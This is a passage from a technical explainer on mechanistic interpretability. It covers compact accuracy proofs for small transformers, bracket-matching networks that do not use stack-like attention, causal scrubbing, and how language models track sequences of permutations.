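The result also depends on how well the proof handles these worst cases. Suppose two parts of a network depend on the same input number. A proof that takes the worst case for each part separately may use 5 for that number in one part and 60 in the other, which is impossible. The researchers avoided most of this error by moving the shared effect into one of the parts before taking the worst cases. Without this step, the guarantee in the last row of the table would have been 34.9 per cent instead of 70.2, for about the same number of operations.

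They tried 102 proof strategies. Some simplified the attention scores to a single pattern, in which larger numbers score higher. With these strategies, the guarantee tended to be better for networks whose scores were closer to that pattern, even when the proofs were equally long. This is evidence that the guarantee reflects how well the explanation fits the network, as well as the effort put into the proof.

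### How small errors add up

The single pattern accounts for nearly all of the attention scores. The rest is noise in which the researchers found no structure. The network calculates the scores by multiplying four matrices. Multiplying out the leftover parts of these matrices shows that the noise can shift two scores relative to each other by about 2. The scores of neighbouring numbers differ by about 7, so the noise is too small to put them in the wrong order.

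A compact proof has to avoid that multiplication because it takes a lot of computation. It can instead calculate the most that each of the four matrices could stretch any vector, then multiply those four numbers together. This gives a limit of about 47, which assumes that the errors in each matrix line up perfectly with those in the next. Noise of that size could outweigh a difference of six between two numbers. Proofs using the estimates of attention noise that took the least computation guaranteed only about 32 per cent accuracy, compared with 68 per cent for a more careful estimate.

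Each additional matrix or layer makes this problem worse. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason why random errors fail to line up. If so, even a good explanation could not supply one. They suggest that future work might settle for arguments about how these errors typically behave, which would give up the strict guarantee.

### A verifier for permutation networks

Wu and colleagues applied the method to multiplication in S<sub>5</sub>. They wrote a program, the verifier, that takes a network's weights and an explanation of them. The explanation labels each neuron with an irrep and with its vectors in the ρ-set circuit. The verifier then works as follows:

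1. It builds an idealised network from the labels, after checking that the labelled vectors have the structure the circuit requires.
2. It finds the idealised network's margin, which is the right answer's logit minus the highest wrong one. The idealised circuit treats all input pairs alike, so a single run gives the margin for all 14,400.
3. For each input pair, it calculates a limit on how far the real logits can stray from the idealised ones. It gets this limit from the differences between the two sets of weights and the activity of the neurons, without computing the 120 real logits.
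4. It counts the input pairs for which the margin is larger than this limit. Their share of all pairs is the guaranteed accuracy.

The fourth step works because the real network can lose its lead in only two ways: the right answer's logit may be lower than in the idealised network, or a wrong answer's logit may be higher. The limit covers both together, so

real margin ≥ idealised margin − limit on straying

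To illustrate the count, suppose the task has only four inputs and the idealised network has a margin of 2.5 on each.

| Input (invented) | Idealised margin | Limit on straying | Counted? | Real margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5 | 0.6 | Yes | 2.2 |
| B | 2.5 | 1.9 | Yes | 1.8 |
| C | 2.5 | 3.1 | No | 1.4 |
| D | 2.5 | 4.0 | No | −0.3 |

The verifier guarantees 50 per cent accuracy, while the true accuracy is 75 per cent. It does not use the last column. The network answers input C correctly, but the verifier cannot confirm this because the limit allows for more deviation than actually occurs.

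A false explanation cannot push the guarantee above the true accuracy. On input D the real margin is negative, so by the inequality the limit must exceed the idealised margin, whichever idealised network the verifier starts from. Someone could submit labels for a circuit with a margin of 100, but the real network's weights would then be so far from the idealised ones that the limit on input D would be above 100. The verifier does not assume that any part of the explanation is correct, including the structure that lets it use a single run in the second step.

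This property also makes it legitimate to look for a favourable explanation. The program that labelled the neurons was unreliable at sorting their vectors into clusters, so Wu and colleagues ran it several times on each network and kept the labels that gave the highest guarantee. Choosing the best run can only bring the guarantee closer to the true value, whereas in most tests it would be cherry-picking.

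### Results for S<sub>5</sub>

The verifier took 0.75 seconds per network on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force, which runs every input. The verifier's advantage should grow with the size of the group, because brute force computes a logit for every answer to every input pair and the verifier does not. These times exclude finding the explanation.

For 45 of the 100 networks, the verifier guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent. Most of the other guarantees were zero, and the average over all 100 was 50.4 per cent.

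The earlier explanations gave no useful guarantee for any network. For the coset account, Wu and colleagues built a separate verifier that idealises each neuron by averaging its inputs over cosets. The account does not specify how strongly a neuron responds when the product lies outside its coset, so the verifier has to assume the weakest response. The idealised networks still had positive margins, but the bounds on how far the real networks could stray from them were far larger. The account also omits the bias, a fixed amount that the network adds to each logit. Because the biases in the trained networks were large, Wu and colleagues trained new networks without them, but the guarantee was still zero. The matrix account treats the ReLU step as a black box, so it provides no quicker way to check that step.

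The 55 networks that fell short of 95 per cent included all 45 that did not fit the combined explanation, either because their shared vector varied or because they were missing pairs of vectors. (By coincidence, the number that did fit was also 55.) Either fault breaks the argument that all inputs are equivalent. These networks still answered correctly, and how they did so is only partly understood. One clue is that where the shared vector varied, its different versions all lay in a single plane.

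The remaining ten or so networks fitted the explanation but still missed the threshold. The average guarantee for all 55 networks that fitted was 91.7 per cent, so these ten averaged between 54 and 77 per cent. Noise in their weights, slack in the calculation or a departure from the explanation that the researchers did not notice could each account for the shortfall.

A guarantee of accuracy also gives little information about how confident a network is. When Wu and colleagues adapted the verifier to bound the loss, which depends on how strongly a network favours the right answer, they got no meaningful result.

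### A ReLU layer that computes an integral

Zhong and colleagues showed that the ReLU layer of a Pizza network doubles an angle, but they did so by trying every input. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) explained how the layer does it. They trained 151 transformers with fixed attention to add modulo 59 and examined one of them closely. Its 512 neurons fell into four groups, with frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22.

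Each neuron in a group has aligned phases, so a single phase φ describes it. Its input is cos(w(a − b)/2), a factor common to the whole group, multiplied by cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ). Its weight to the logit for answer c is proportional to cos(wc + 2φ). Leaving out the common factor, the group contributes

Σ ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) × cos(wc + 2φ), summed over its neurons

The phases are spread fairly evenly round the circle, so the sum resembles estimating the area under a curve by adding up narrow rectangles. Each neuron supplies one rectangle, whose width depends on the size of the neuron's weights and whose height depends on its response to the input. As the number of neurons grows, the sum approaches an integral over all phases.

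To evaluate the integral, let θ = w(a + b)/2 + φ. The second cosine becomes cos(2θ − w(a + b − c)), which expands to

cos(2θ) cos(w(a + b − c)) + sin(2θ) sin(w(a + b − c))

The sine part cancels out over a full turn, because ReLU(cos θ) is the same for θ and −θ while sin(2θ) changes sign. In the cosine part, cos(w(a + b − c)) does not depend on θ, so it can move outside the integral:

cos(w(a + b − c)) × ∫ ReLU(cos θ) cos(2θ) dθ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

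Restoring the common factor gives the Pizza formula. A negative factor flips the sign of every neuron's input, which has the same effect as adding 180° to θ. That leaves cos(2θ) unchanged, so only the factor's absolute value matters.

A finite number of neurons gives an approximation. With eight evenly spaced neurons of equal weight, the sum for the right answer would vary between about 0.60 and 0.79, depending on a + b, instead of staying at 0.67. The network Yip and colleagues studied has far more neurons, and its error was between 3 and 5 per cent at each of the four frequencies.

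The compact bound on this error relies on the slope of the curve never exceeding 2. Within each rectangle, the curve can therefore differ from the rectangle's height by at most twice the distance from the neuron's phase. Adding up these differences takes one pass over the neurons and covers every input. The bounds were between 48 and 70 per cent of the integral's typical size. Anything below 100 per cent is better than knowing nothing about the layer, but these bounds are 11 to 16 times larger than the actual errors. Most of the excess arises because rectangles overlap in some places and leave gaps in others, and these errors partly cancel. Yip and colleagues found no way to account for this cancellation with little computation.

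The account held for many, but not all, of the other seeds. In 100 of the 151 networks, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output. These networks had 358 groups of neurons in total. In 82 per cent of the groups, the integral, whose typical size is 0.85, was accurate to within 0.1.

Even where the integral fits well, it describes only part of the network. In the closely studied network, the Pizza formula explained 86 per cent of the variance in the logits and the Clock formula explained 98 per cent, although fixed attention is supposed to produce a Pizza. When Yip and colleagues split the ReLU into x/2 and |x|/2, the Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance in the logits from the absolute-value part. The discrepancy came from a weaker wave in most neurons, at twice the main frequency, which adds the same term as the accompanying Pizza and fills in the blind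 spot. The error bound covers only the main wave, so it does not guarantee the network's accuracy.

### Interpreting a loose bound

A high guarantee from a short proof is strong evidence for an explanation, because the real weights must be close to those of the idealised circuit. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a study of what makes an interpretation good, values the method for assessing accuracy and simplicity together. A tighter bound indicates a more accurate explanation, and a shorter proof indicates a simpler one. Interventions, by contrast, can refute an explanation but do less to confirm one, as the networks that add modulo 53 showed.

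A low guarantee is much harder to interpret. The explanation may be wrong for that network, as it was when neurons did not share a vector. It may be true but incomplete, which is how Wu and colleagues regard the coset account. Or the proof may be looser than necessary, like the max-of-K proof whose guarantee doubled when the researchers rearranged its worst cases. Wu and colleagues concede that their coset verifier may have made needlessly harsh assumptions, since turning an informal explanation into a proof involves further choices. Its score of zero is therefore weak evidence against the coset account.

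In a small network, researchers can often find the cause by measuring the actual deviation. Yip and colleagues compared the bound of up to 70 per cent with the actual error of 3 to 5 per cent, which showed that the integral was a good description and the proof was at fault. But this check requires running the network on every input, which compact proofs are meant to avoid. It is practical here only because the networks are tiny. The largest has 512 neurons, and computing the exact accuracy for S<sub>5</sub> takes about two seconds.

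### Attempts on larger networks

Researchers have so far had to write a new proof by hand for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to automate this with a crosscoder, a second network that learns to describe the activity in many layers of a model using one shared list of features. A general procedure then turns any crosscoder into a proof. In tests on a 33-million-weight language model that writes simple stories, the bounds were informative for single ReLU-type layers but not for the whole model. Each layer can magnify the error from earlier layers and then adds its own, which is a larger-scale version of the problem Gross and colleagues found in a product of four matrices.

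Some of the error arises because several features affect the same neuron, but the proof follows only the strongest. On average, the strongest feature supplied 30 per cent of the input a neuron received from features. Penalising such overlaps when training the crosscoder raised this share to 60 per cent, and the crosscoder still reproduced the model's activity almost as well. It may therefore be possible to choose explanations partly for how easily they lead to proofs.

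Other work guarantees that a model and its explanation agree over a limited range of inputs, without trying to bound accuracy. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents algorithms that find circuits in image-recognition networks that are guaranteed to agree with the full network throughout a continuous region of inputs. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, study simpler networks trained to stand in for parts of a language model. For a sentence and its paraphrases, they calculate an upper limit on how much the stand-in's output can differ from the original's. They also search for inputs that make the difference as large as possible, which gives a lower limit on the largest difference.

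Having both limits helps distinguish a real mismatch from a loose bound. In the language model GPT-2, both limits rose in later layers, so the stand-ins were less faithful there. A rise in the upper limit alone could have meant only that the proof was getting weaker. Retraining one stand-in to keep the upper limit small reduced that limit by about 90 per cent. The method still treats each layer separately, because current verification tools cannot follow the whole range of inputs through a full language model.

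## Matching brackets: correct networks that do not use a stack

A compact proof works only if the network stays close to an idealised circuit. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2023) found that transformers can match brackets almost perfectly with attention patterns that look nothing like a stack, which is the textbook method and the obvious idealised circuit for this task. They also proved that, under certain assumptions, all correct networks share one property.

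### Balanced strings and the stack

A string of brackets is balanced if every opening bracket has a later closing bracket of the same type and no two pairs cross. `({})` is balanced, but `({)}` is not. The balanced strings with k types of bracket form a Dyck language. Wen and colleagues limited how deeply the brackets could nest and trained networks to predict the next bracket from those before it. A new bracket may open whenever the depth is below the limit, but a closing bracket must match the most recent opening bracket that is still unclosed.

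A stack stores the open brackets in a pile. The program puts each opening bracket on top and takes the top one off when a closing bracket arrives. After `{()()`, only `{` is left, so if a closing bracket comes next, it must be `}`.

A transformer has no stack, but attention could do the same lookup. At the last bracket read, an attention head would put nearly all its weight on the most recent unclosed opening bracket and copy its type. After `{()()`, it would skip the four round brackets and attend to the `{`. Wen and colleagues call this attention pattern stack-like.

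Inserting a matched pair into a string leaves the final stack unchanged, because the pair's closing bracket removes what its opening bracket added. For example, the same brackets may follow `{()` and `{()()()()`. A correct network's predictions must therefore stay the same however many matched pairs are inserted, whether or not the network uses a stack.

### The balance condition

Wen and colleagues turned this invariant into a condition on the weights of a two-layer transformer. They assumed that the first layer supplies only the type and depth of each bracket. In the second layer, let q be the last bracket read, a(q, x) the positive attention weight from q to an earlier bracket x, and v(x) the vector of x. Layer normalisation rescales the weighted sum of these vectors to a fixed length, and a final layer makes the prediction from q and the rescaled sum.

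The balance condition is that the two brackets of a matched pair cancel out:

a(q, open) v(open) + a(q, close) v(close) = 0

This has to hold for every type of bracket, every depth and every q. (Layer normalisation also subtracts the average of a vector's values, so the sum needs to be zero only after that subtraction.)

To see why the condition is necessary, compare a string that starts with `{` with one that starts with `(`, each followed by n copies of `()`. The next closing bracket must be `}` in the first string and `)` in the second. Both strings end in the same bracket at the same depth, so only the first bracket distinguishes them. If its contribution is c and each matched pair leaves a remainder m, attention produces a vector in the direction of

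c + n × m

Suppose c has length 1 and m has length 0.1. After 1,000 pairs, the remainders add up to a vector of length 100. Layer normalisation then shrinks the vectors for the two strings to the fixed length, leaving an angle of only about one degree between them. This angle approaches zero as more pairs are added, so eventually the final layer cannot give the two strings different answers unless m is zero. Like the pumping lemma, a classic tool for studying formal languages, the argument works by repeating part of a string.

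Real training data has a maximum length, so m does not have to be exactly zero. A string of N brackets contains at most about N/2 matched pairs, and the network stays accurate as long as their combined remainder does not obscure the contribution of the open brackets. Wen and colleagues proved an approximate version of the theorem for this case. If the error is low and the final layer is not too sensitive to small changes in its input, the remainder must be small compared with the other contributions, and this limit gets stricter as the strings get longer.

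The condition restricts attention only loosely. An opening bracket can receive three times as much attention as its partner, provided that the partner's vector is three times as long and points the opposite way. The ratio of the two weights must be the same from every q, because the vectors cannot change with q, but the weights are otherwise free. Wen and colleagues conclude that one can nearly randomise a layer's attention pattern without changing what the network does.

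### Matching brackets with uniform attention

Even uniform attention, which gives every earlier position the same weight, can satisfy the condition. The two brackets of a pair then need vectors that are exact opposites. One way to arrange this is to keep a separate tally for each type of bracket at each level of nesting. An opening bracket adds one to its tally and its partner subtracts one. For the string `{({}`, the contributions are:

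| Bracket | Level of its pair | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| `{` | 1 | +1 to curly, level 1 |
| `(` | 2 | +1 to round, level 2 |
| `{` | 3 | +1 to curly, level 3 |
| `}` | 3 | −1 to curly, level 3 |

The last two contributions cancel, which leaves a curly bracket open at level 1 and a round one at level 2. The depth after the last bracket is 2, so the final layer checks level 2 and allows `)` as the next closing bracket. Inserting another `{}` would not change the tallies. Attention averages the contributions instead of summing them, so longer strings give smaller numbers, but layer normalisation scales them back up.

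The first layer can also find the depth with uniform attention. If opening brackets count as +1 and closing ones as −1, their average is the depth divided by the number of positions. A marker at the start of the string lets the layer correct for that number. Here, the string and its marker fill five positions, so the average is 2/5. The marker contributes 1/5, and dividing 2/5 by 1/5 gives a depth of 2.

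The tallies hold the same information as a stack: which type of bracket is open at each level. But the network recomputes them from the whole string at every position, whereas a stack changes only at the top. The attention pattern would not reveal the nesting to a researcher. The depth limit matters because each additional level needs its own tallies.

### The limits of reading one component

Wen and colleagues proved that a single weight matrix can be as uninformative as flat attention. Their argument uses pruning, which means setting some of a network's weights to zero and leaving the rest unchanged. They showed that a sufficiently large transformer with random weights almost certainly contains a good approximation of any given smaller transformer, which pruning alone can uncover.

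Suppose one weight in the small network is 0.5, and the large network has four parallel connections with random weights −0.71, 0.32, 0.88 and 0.17. Keeping only the second and fourth gives a combined weight of 0.49. Having more connections can make the error as small as desired. The proof repeats this for every weight in the small network and limits how far the errors can grow from layer to layer.

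Removing different weights from the same random network can therefore produce two transformers that run different algorithms. The surviving weights keep their random values. The algorithm depends on how these weights combine across the network, so it can't be identified from a single matrix.

The theorem assumes that the large network's weights are drawn independently from a uniform distribution, and that the small network's weights and inputs stay within fixed limits. It proves that a network can have uninformative parts, not that training produces them. It also does not rule out understanding a network by studying all its parts together. Wen and colleagues criticise methods that examine parts in isolation, which they call myopic.

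### Attention patterns after training

Wen and colleagues trained two kinds of two-layer transformer to find out what training produces. Some were standard networks, with or without information about each bracket's position. In the others, they fixed the first layer so that it supplied only each bracket's type and depth, as in the theorem, and tried several ways of encoding type and depth as vectors.

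The networks shown in the paper all reached at least 97 per cent accuracy, but most of their attention patterns were not stack-like. Networks with the same design but different random starting weights had different patterns. The patterns still varied when the first layer was fixed, which leaves training much less freedom. The paper shows that other solutions are common, but it gives no count of the stack-like networks, so the exact proportion is unclear.

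Networks that were accurate on strings of the usual length had not necessarily learned a fully general method. Wen and colleagues tested them on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times as long as those in training. They also measured how far each network with a fixed first layer departed from the balance condition. Networks with larger departures tended to do worse on the long strings, as the theorem predicts, because small remainders add up. The paper plots this relationship but does not report a correlation coefficient. According to its appendix, the correlation did not appear with Dyck prefixes, which are strings that may still have open brackets at the end. The evidence that the theorem matters in practice is therefore weaker than the support for the theorem itself.

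The researchers then trained networks to be balanced. They put balanced brackets in front of a training string, compared the network's logits with those for the string alone, and added the difference to the loss. This penalises a network for violating the invariant but doesn't specify which attention pattern it should use. The penalty reduced departures from balance and improved accuracy on long strings. Some of the permutation networks had learned a symmetry of their task without any such penalty, but these networks satisfied the invariant only roughly after ordinary training.

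### Causal scrubbing of a bracket classifier

If single components can mislead, a test of an explanation should cover the whole network. *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes such a test and applies it to a three-layer transformer with two attention heads per layer. The transformer classified strings of up to 40 round brackets as balanced or unbalanced, and was right 99.99 per cent of the time on random strings.

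A network needs no stack to match brackets of only one type. A string is balanced if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and if, reading from the right, the opening brackets never outnumber the closing ones. The researchers believed that their network made these checks separately. One head in the second layer and one in the third compared the totals, and the other head in the third layer checked the depth.

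All three relied on a first-layer head that measured the proportion of opening brackets from each position to the end of the string. At an opening bracket, this head spread its attention fairly evenly over the later positions. Opening and closing brackets contributed vectors in almost exactly opposite directions, so a matched pair roughly cancelled. This mechanism is close to the uniform-attention solution that Wen and colleagues later constructed, but the network here was trained for a different version of the task.

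Causal scrubbing tests such an explanation by making every replacement of the network's internal activity that should be harmless if the explanation is correct. For example, the depth head should behave the same on the balanced string `()` as on `())`, which passes the depth check but has too many closing brackets. The counting heads should behave the same on `()` as on `())(()`, which has equal totals but fails the depth check. The researchers could therefore run the network on `()` with the depth head's output taken from `())` and the counting heads' outputs taken from `())(()`. Both replacement strings are unbalanced, but the network should still classify `()` as balanced. The parts that are irrelevant under the explanation receive their activity from a random string.

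The procedure works backwards from the output, replacing activity at every step the explanation covers. Redwood Research preferred to use activity from real inputs rather than zeros or averages because real activity stays within the network's normal range.

The researchers scored each hypothesis by the share of the loss it recovered. A score of 100 per cent means the scrubbed network did as well as the original, and 0 per cent means it did as badly as the original with its answers shuffled among the strings.

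| Hypothesis | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| Two heads compare the totals and one checks the depth | 88% |
| The counting heads also check that the first bracket opens | 93% |
| The counting heads get their information from the first-layer head | 88% |
| The depth head combines separate checks at every position | 77% |
| The same, with a more accurate formula for the proportions | 84% |
| The detailed accounts of all three heads together | 72% |

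The scores generally fell as the explanation became more specific, because each added detail permits more replacements, giving the network more chances to fail. Correcting a detail raised them. For example, adding the check on the first bracket raised the score from 88 to 93 per cent.

These percentages are less impressive than they look, and recovering 72 per cent of the loss clearly doesn't mean that 72 per cent of the mechanism is understood. Only 26 per cent of the strings were balanced. A program that ignored the string and always gave a 26 per cent chance of balance would have a loss of 0.57, compared with 4.30 for the shuffled answers. It would therefore score 87 per cent, higher than three of the six hypotheses. Its score is so high because the network was extremely confident, so shuffling the answers produces confident mistakes, which greatly increase the loss. The scrubbed network's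 own confident mistakes also add heavily to its loss, so a score below 87 per cent doesn't mean that the explanation is worthless.

Comparisons between hypotheses are more useful, but they can mislead too. The first hypothesis left out the check on the first bracket, and its score of 88 per cent did not reveal the omission. Equal totals and an opening first bracket often go together with balance, so a slightly wrong description can score well. In another experiment, the researchers split the depth head's input into several terms and took each from a different string. This more specific hypothesis recovered 84 per cent instead of 77. They concluded that the improvement was spurious, because mixing terms from several strings had diluted the misleading signals that any one string would carry. They suggested letting an adversary choose among the permitted replacements, so that a hypothesis could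 not benefit from lucky ones.

Redwood Research acknowledges that an incorrect hypothesis could pass causal scrubbing even without lucky replacements. This is possible because the method checks only whether a part of the network responds similarly to inputs that the explanation groups together.

### Predicting which rule a network will apply

Two explanations that fit all the available data may still predict different results for new inputs. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that such predictions should decide between them. In its example, a translation model may be using gender directly or using a person's profession as a stand-in for it. Both explanations can be reproducible, and only their predictions for unfamiliar data distinguish them.

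In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 transformers to classify strings of round brackets. They excluded from training every string that has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but is not properly nested, such as `)(`. On the remaining strings, a network that only counts brackets is as accurate as one that checks the nesting. The researchers then tested the networks on the excluded strings.

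The networks had one, two or three layers and two or four heads per layer, with three strengths of weight decay and 15 runs for each combination. All reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on the familiar kinds of string. On the new kinds, 66 networks accepted every string, as pure counting requires, and 61 of those had a single layer. Only three rejected every string, as the nesting rule requires, though another 25 rejected at least 90 per cent. Two-layer networks were the most likely to favour the nesting rule. Changing only the random starting weights or the order of the data could shift the share of new strings accepted by more than 90 percentage points.

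Another 18 networks accepted a new string if it began with an opening bracket and rejected it otherwise. They could not have used this rule on familiar strings, because it would have accepted half of the unbalanced ones. All 18 had one layer and no weight decay. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training. Many other one-layer networks seemed to use it temporarily during training, and weight decay may remove it. If so, a network can contain a second mechanism that has no visible effect until the inputs change.

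Competing mechanisms also occur in full-sized language models. *Failure by Interference*, a 2025 study, examined why models with 124 million to 7 billion weights make mistakes with balanced brackets. Many attention heads and neurons made their own predictions. Some were right across a wide range of inputs, while others were unreliable and promoted wrong brackets. The models made errors when the unreliable parts outweighed the reliable ones, even though the correct mechanism was present. Strengthening the reliable parts improved performance substantially.

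Li and colleagues checked whether attention on familiar strings showed signs of the nesting rule. They marked each position at which closing brackets outnumbered opening ones, since a single such position shows that a string is not properly nested. Some heads consistently gave more attention either to these positions or to the rest. They called a head hierarchical if it did so on at least 80 per cent of the strings that contained both kinds of position.

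Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those with a hierarchical head went on to reject most of the new strings. However, only 68 per cent of the networks that rejected most of the new strings had such a head. This is unsurprising, since Wen and colleagues showed that a network can follow the nesting rule with uniform attention.

Li and colleagues also tested how well a network's design predicts whether it follows the nesting rule. They ranked held-out networks by how likely each was to follow the rule, and scored each ranking by how often it placed a network that followed it above one that did not, so guessing would score 0.5. Ranking by the presence of a hierarchical head scored 0.85, but ranking by depth, width and weight decay alone scored 0.95. When the held-out networks had combinations of depth and weight decay that the predictor had not seen, the design-based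 score fell to 0.54 and the head-based score to 0.73. Attention is therefore most useful for predicting the behaviour of networks unlike those already tested, but it is still far from reliable.

The researchers then tested whether the networks needed these attention patterns by replacing the attention in every head with uniform attention. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6 per cent on average. On the new strings, the effect depended on the kind of head a network had. Some heads always gave more attention to the positions that broke the nesting rule, and networks with these heads followed the rule less once attention was uniform. Other heads changed their preference according to whether the last bracket itself broke the rule. Networks with heads of this second kind followed the rule more closely once attention was uniform, so these heads work against the nesting rule even though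 they are a sign of it.

This reversal depends on how one classifies the heads. Li and colleagues found it when they sorted heads by their behaviour on the new strings. When they instead sorted them by their behaviour on familiar strings, the information one would use to make a real prediction, removing the patterns tended to weaken the nesting rule for both kinds of head. A quarter of the heads that switched preference on familiar strings behaved differently on the new ones, which may explain the discrepancy. The experiment still shows that an ablation on familiar inputs can be a poor guide to what a part does elsewhere, since the effects on familiar and new strings were only weakly correlated (0.24).

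Li and colleagues found a less dramatic result on a second task, in which they studied 79 language models that turn English statements into questions. From "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model should produce "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" by moving the main verb's auxiliary to the front. A model that moves the first auxiliary instead would start with "Doesn't". The training sentences fitted both rules. In 59 models, an early head attended to the main auxiliary. Of these models, 76 per cent favoured the correct rule on new sentences, which is only modestly higher than the share for all 79 models, about two-thirds, implied by the reported figures. Removing the heads' attention patterns changed accuracy on the new sentences by less than one percentage point.

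## Following a sequence of swaps: two ways to track state

A network that matches brackets must track which ones are open as it reads. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) studied a more general problem of this kind in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* They trained language models to read a long sequence of permutations and give the order of the items after each one. The models learned one of two mechanisms, either combining the permutations in larger and larger blocks or first computing the parity of the result and then working out the rest.

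Suppose the items start as ABCDE. The first permutation swaps the first and fourth items, which gives DBCAE. The second moves the third item to the end, which gives DBAEC. The model sees one symbol for each permutation, and at every step it has to output the symbol for the current order, or state. Li and colleagues write a<sub>0</sub>a<sub>1</sub> for doing a<sub>0</sub> first and a<sub>1</sub> second. This reverses the convention for the networks that multiply just two permutations, where xy means doing y first.

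### Why permutations stand for other tasks

David Barrington proved in 1986 that many other problems can be rewritten as tracking permutations of five items. They include evaluating Boolean expressions and running any finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. A finite automaton can match brackets up to a fixed depth, for example, because only a limited number of combinations of brackets can be open at once.

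Three items are not enough for this, because tracking S<sub>3</sub> reduces to two simple counts. Group theorists call groups that break down in this way solvable. S<sub>5</sub> is not solvable, because its even permutations (A<sub>5</sub>) do not break down any further. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) showed that solvability affects how many layers a transformer needs. For a solvable system, a fixed number of layers is enough for inputs of any length, although the layers must get wider as the input grows. For a non-solvable one, no fixed number is enough at a reasonable width and precision, unless the problem classes TC<sup>0</sup> and NC<sup>1</sup> are the same. TC<sup>0</sup> contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve if their gates can count. In NC<sup>1</sup>, the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Nobody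 has proved that the classes differ, and *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (November 2026) still treats this as a conjecture.

### Four candidate algorithms

A person would probably use the sequential algorithm, which applies the permutations one at a time. A transformer could do the same with one step per layer, but 100 permutations would then take about 100 layers. Liu and colleagues call a solution a shortcut if its number of layers grows more slowly than the length of the input.

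The parallel algorithm is a shortcut for S<sub>3</sub> that needs only a fixed number of layers. The six permutations act on a triangle as turns by 0, 1 or 2 thirds of a circle, with or without a flip afterwards. A flip reverses the direction of every later turn. The final turn is therefore the sum of all the turns modulo 3, where a turn counts as positive if an even number of flips came before it and as negative otherwise. The triangle ends up flipped exactly when the total number of flips is odd. Attention can compute such sums over all positions at once.

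The associative algorithm works for any group. Because a<sub>0</sub>a<sub>1</sub>a<sub>2</sub>a<sub>3</sub> = (a<sub>0</sub>a<sub>1</sub>)(a<sub>2</sub>a<sub>3</sub>), the network can multiply neighbouring permutations first and then multiply the results. The table follows four permutations of three items: swap the first two, swap the last two, move the last item to the front, and swap the last two again. Each cell shows what the stored permutation would do to the row ABC.

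| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | BAC | ACB | CAB | ACB |
| After layer 1 | BAC | BCA | BAC | CBA |
| After layer 2 | BAC | BCA | ABC | ACB |

In layer 1, position 2 combines the first two permutations into "move the first item to the end" (BCA), and position 4 combines the last two into "swap the two ends" (CBA). In layer 2, position 4 combines these two results. Swapping the ends of BCA gives ACB, the correct final order. The items themselves are never in the order CBA during the sequence. The layer 1 cell at position 4 describes what the last two permutations do to any starting order.

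Each layer doubles the number of permutations a block can cover, so seven layers are enough for 128. Liu and colleagues proved that a similar construction can simulate any finite automaton, using layers whose width grows at most quadratically with the number of states.

Li and colleagues added the parity-associative algorithm, which they had not found in earlier work. The network's early layers compute the parity of the result by counting the odd permutations. In the example, three of the four are odd, so the result is odd and must be BAC, ACB or CBA. The network then uses associative steps to find the remaining information, called the parity complement. The researchers deliberately leave open how a network combines two complements. For S<sub>3</sub>, combining them also requires the parity, because a flip in one block reverses the turns in the next.

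### Predictions for patching and probing

Each algorithm should leave a recognisable signature in a network's internal activity. To look for these signatures, Li and colleagues used activation patching on pairs of sequences, an original and an altered version that differed only in the first permutation. One layer at a time, they replaced the altered run's activity with the original run's, from the first position up to some later position. They then measured how far this restored the original answer.

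In the associative algorithm, information about the first permutation passes from position 1 to positions 2, 4, 8 and so on. The deeper the layer, the more positions one has to restore. The researchers also trained linear probes on each layer to read the current state and its parity. The table gives the expected results.

| Algorithm | Positions to restore after layers 1, 2 and 3 | State probe | Parity probe |
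|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 2, 3, 4 | Reads one more step per layer | Improves with the state probe, or fails |
| Parallel | All of them, once its few layers are complete | Perfect after a few layers | Perfect after a few layers |
| Associative | 2, 4, 8 | Reads twice as many steps per layer | Improves with the state probe, or fails |
| Parity-associative | 2, 4, 8 if both answers have the same parity; otherwise all, once parity is computed | Reads twice as many steps per layer | Perfect after a few layers |

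### Two clusters of models

The researchers generated one million different sequences of 100 permutations for S<sub>3</sub> and another million for S<sub>5</sub>. They trained on 90 per cent and kept the rest for analysis. Most experiments started from Pythia-160M, a 160-million-weight language model already trained on ordinary text. Others started from GPT-2 models, different sizes of Pythia, or random weights.

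For both S<sub>3</sub> and S<sub>5</sub>, the patching results fell into two broad clusters, one matching the associative algorithm and the other the parity-associative algorithm. Two runs that differed only in the order of the training data could fall into different clusters. Probing gave the same grouping of models.

In both clusters, the length of sequence whose state a probe could read grew roughly exponentially with depth. In parity-associative models, parity probes succeeded in early to middle layers, well before the state probes. On S<sub>3</sub>, a state probe at about the second layer gave the right answer a probability of one third, as expected if it could read only the parity. In associative models, the parity probe either failed at every layer or worked only at the last. These models must still have had the information, because the state determines its parity, but not in a form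 that a linear probe could read.

Patching gave similar results when the researchers separated the pairs by parity. If the original and altered sequences led to answers of the same parity, both kinds of model showed the doubling pattern. If the parities differed, the parity-associative models determined the parity at around layers 3 to 5. After those layers, restoring only part of the sequence moved the prediction towards the original answer but left it with the wrong parity.

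No model matched the sequential or the fully parallel algorithm. This is unsurprising for the sequential algorithm, because Pythia-160M has only 12 layers. The result for S<sub>3</sub> is more informative, because a fully parallel solution with few layers exists and the models did not learn it. The parity-associative models used the part of that solution that counts flips, but not the part that adds up the turns.

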